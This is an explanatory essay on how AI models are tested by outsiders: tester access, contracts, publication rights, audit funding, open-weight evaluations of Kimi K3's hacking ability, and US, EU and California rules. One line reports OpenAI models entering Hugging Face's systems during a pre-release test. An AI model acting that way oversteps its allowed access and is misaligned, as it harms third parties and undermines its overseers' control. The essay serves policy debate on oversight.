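Laboratories can point to several protections. Virus Bulletin publishes failures as well as passes, and AMTSO's Standard requires testers to disclose their funding. If a laboratory with 20 paying vendors gave one of them an undeserved award, the other 19 would object. Vendors also benefit from advertising an award only if buyers trust the laboratory that gave it.

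The laboratories' record partly supports this defence. Three of them revoked Qihoo's awards in 2015 and lost it as a customer, at least for a time. But a laboratory that punishes an obvious cheat may still set a low pass mark. All 41 products passed Virus Bulletin's test in 2020, which suited both the laboratory and its customers. The products may all have been good, though, and buyers can apply a stricter standard because Virus Bulletin publishes the scores.

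Testers can instead charge their readers. NSS Labs sold its comparative reports to companies that bought security products, but it also did private work for vendors, and it closed in 2020. Consumer Reports buys the products it tests and accepts no advertising. This policy protects it from vendors' influence but doesn't guarantee a good method, as the dispute over its altered viruses showed.

Whoever pays for a test, the laboratory can usually get the product without the vendor's help, as NSS Labs did with CrowdStrike's Falcon. A vendor that withdraws its fees can't easily keep the laboratory from getting a product that is on sale.

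### What testers of AI models depend on

Testers can also buy access to an AI model once it is on sale. This lets them run some checks of its safeguards, although the company can see what they are doing and close their account. But they can't measure what the model can do without its safeguards, or test it before release, when the results could still change the company's plans.

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. The company also limited usage, so they soon reached the cap and couldn't run large tests.

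Such limits can make a result almost meaningless. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve AISI's Zero Energy range, and it completed 11 runs for AISI. A tester who could do only one run at a time would need almost three weeks for 11 runs of that length, and could finish only two in five days. Even if both succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate would be 16% to 100%, compared with 72% to 100% for 11 successes in 11 runs.

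AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes how long different kinds of tests take. The quickest are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. AISI warns that these tests have low accuracy and may miss a model's most advanced abilities. Tests that support meaningful conclusions take one to two weeks, and the most thorough take several weeks. A tester with only a few days would therefore have to rely on the least informative kind.

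AISI also lists what testers need from a company:

- a version of the model without trained refusals, alongside the version that customers will get
- the ability to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to train the model further
- regular discussions with the staff who know the model best, including about the company's own results
- a guarantee that the company won't record the tests

Without that guarantee, a company could learn the test questions, and they could end up in the training data of its next model.

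AISI saves time by designing its tests and drafting the report before it receives the model. This also makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. AISI was also considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" version that is similar enough to the final model. Such testing could miss capabilities that only the final model has. For example, only the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's "Cooling Tower" range.

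Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily. Chan attributed the short testing periods and limited connections to the same problem. To stay on good terms with a company, a tester might choose milder wording or accept a week of testing without asking for three, neither of which requires falsifying anything. This is one person's view, but it carries some weight because a current employee of a testing organisation would have more reason to keep quiet.

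Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that models should be tested during training because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. OpenAI's models had just entered Hugging Face's systems during a pre-release test, which supports his argument. Earlier testing would also reduce the rush before a launch, but companies would have to give outside testers access sooner and for longer.

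### Contracts and the right to publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies usually negotiate a separate contract for each outside assessment that involves confidential information, and that the public rarely sees the terms. The company can have considerable influence over when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the tester publishes.

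A few terms have become public. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR said that its other published reports had not required such approval. The reason is understandable, but a right to approve the whole text also lets a company remove criticism.

Funding can be confidential too. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but before the disclosure, readers who assumed that the benchmark was independent had no way to know about OpenAI's role.

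A company that can block publication can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten testers examine a model, and three find serious faults. If the company blocks those three reports, readers see only the seven that found none. Under AMTSO's Standard, a vendor can comment on a report but can't veto it. An AI company has a stronger case for removing details, such as a working jailbreak, but it could remove them without controlling the conclusions.

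### Testing a model without special access

A company gives up most of its control over testing when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run an exact copy as often as they like. The company can't see the tests, change the version partway through or cut off access.

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported their results on 23 July, so they must have tested a hosted version. They could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted (CAISI, 2026). The assessment doesn't mention any permission from Moonshot, and the model was already publicly available.

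Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, it scored 32% by completing some of the earlier stages of an attack, but it never managed to run code of its choice. The leading American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of "The Last Ones".

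Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in 10 attempts, which shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network without help once it has access. Ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

The institutes tested the American models with some of their safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. They had no such version of Kimi K3, but they reported that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so this probably made less difference than it would have for a better-protected model.

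Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI had said that once the weights were out, it would test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. ExploitBench is public, so other researchers can also check that part of the institutes' results.

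Open weights also let outsiders test a company's claim that it has made a model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said in October it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights. With the weights, researchers can measure the model's hacking ability and see whether further training restores it. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can do this only with its help.

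Running a large model from its published weights is expensive. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least 19 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Publishing weights also helps criminals, who can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. The benefit for testing therefore doesn't justify publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

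### What kind of outside test was it?

A company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model and still not reveal how much they checked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, separates outside assessments by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

Some assessments are meant to confirm the company's own work. Outsiders repeat its tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision. They might ask, for example, whether a capture-the-flag task measures real hacking ability or only skill at puzzles. ExploitBench did this when it checked Anthropic's transcripts. Repeating a test usually requires a nearly identical version of the model and full details of the original procedure, which the Forum admits are often hard to provide.

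Other tests are for robustness, in which outsiders check the company's claims with their own methods. AISI did this with Zero Energy. A fault in the company's method is less likely to affect such a test, although the outsiders may make different mistakes.

The Forum calls the remaining purpose supplementation. The company brings in outside experts because it lacks their skills or needs more staff, and the experts may design a test for it. The Forum says this is less about evaluating the company's claims. Supplementation can improve a company's tests considerably, but it shouldn't reassure a buyer as much as an independent check would.

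The Forum describes its members' practices without setting a standard, and it leaves companies to decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. Brundage and colleagues want more demanding audits and propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors examine | What they still take on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
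| AAL-1 | Mainly particular AI systems | Much of the information the company gives them | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information | Fewer of the company's statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and decisions | Less again, but serious deception is still possible | No |
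| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out serious deception | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | No |

At the lowest level of access, auditors might have to accept a company's word that they were given the same model as its customers. With more access, they could interview staff and inspect the release records. At the highest level, they would need evidence that the company couldn't have faked. This matters because the tested version can differ from the one customers use, as when laboratories scored Qihoo's antivirus product with settings that most users didn't have.

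Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, a report on a model's safeguards would no longer count once the company replaced those safeguards. They propose combining occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies bought more audits. But they say that nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels, for technical and organisational reasons. Even a willing company therefore can't currently buy an audit that rules out serious deception.

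### Should the audited company pay?

The main argument for making AI companies pay for testing is that it is expensive and they have the money. A set of 41 unpublished flaws could cost a tester millions of dollars, and few charities or universities could afford that. The companies also create the risks and profit from the models, so it seems fair for them to pay. Shareholders already rely on financial auditors paid by the companies they audit.

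A company can replace an auditor it finds too strict. An auditor that hopes for another contract may give the company the benefit of the doubt, and companies may shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping around, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

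An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors whom the factories chose and paid often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

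AI companies could likewise pay into a fund, with an independent body choosing the testers, so that companies could no longer reward a lenient tester with more work. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment itself mattered. Rechecking would also be harder for AI than for pollution readings, which have a right answer, because experts could reasonably disagree about whether a model is "Critical". And there may be too few qualified testers to choose from at random.

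A tester can take no money from AI companies and still not be independent. METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs them to provide their models. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so neither relies on company fees, but governments have interests of their own. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Nothing suggests that the donation affected a test, but a government close to the industry may not judge it impartially.

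### What governments ask for

Governments have set computer security standards and tested systems against them for decades. The lawyer Stewart Baker calls this approach "at best a partial success", but also the closest thing to an answer so far (Baker, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*). For AI models, the American government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements.

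Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A company can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

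Thirty days would be much longer than some private testers get. But the order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency responsible for the process, and gives NIST, which includes CAISI, only an advisory role. Officials can share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't require them to publish anything.

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August (Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but didn't publish it. On 9 September, advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking for its release (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy about the tests is sensible, because companies could train their models on published questions. That is a much weaker reason to hide the rules on who gets access, for how long and with what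 consequences.

On 29 September, Trump and technology executives signed an accord in which the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors". Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reports that the accord is voluntary but "morally binding" and includes internal monitoring and board oversight as well as audits. The accord set no dates, but in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

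Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee is to review each company's compliance, but the timetable includes no commitment to publish the auditor's findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai's company sells such audits and could gain from rules that favour established firms. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

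The audits may also leave out the claims that matter most to people worried about hacking. Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies' controls should stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". This responds to the summer's testing incidents. But a model that writes a dangerous exploit because a user asked for one may be working as intended. An auditor could fulfil the accord without measuring a model's hacking ability or trying to jailbreak it.

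The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models but lets them do the work themselves. Companies can choose to sign the Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply, though Meta declined. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders test for serious risks, including cyberattacks, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed or the company searches early and can't find a qualified tester.

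The Code also addresses some of the problems with access and contracts. After release, signatories should give enough outside testers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against those who publish findings responsibly. Companies still choose the testers and send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. The Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model and appoint its own experts to test it, without relying on the company's goodwill.

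California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding, but it requires disclosure rather than outside testing. Large developers must publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, which can include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outsiders were involved. A company could comply by reporting that it used none. The law makes exaggeration riskier by prohibiting materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier bill would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

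| Scheme | Is outside testing compulsory? | Who chooses the tester? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and testing framework | No | The government tests the models itself | No results required |
| White House accord | No | The company | No commitment in the timetable to publish findings |
| EU Code of Practice | Only as a commitment by companies that sign | The company | A summary, where needed |
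| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission decides to test a model | The Commission | No full report required |
| California's SB 53 | No | The company, if it uses one | The extent of outsiders' involvement |

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

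The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would change testers' position the most by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would have a legal right to be there, so their access wouldn't depend on staying on good terms with the company. However, most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. By comparison, in 2026 less than eight months passed between models first completing one of AISI's weakly defended ranges and solving Zero Energy.
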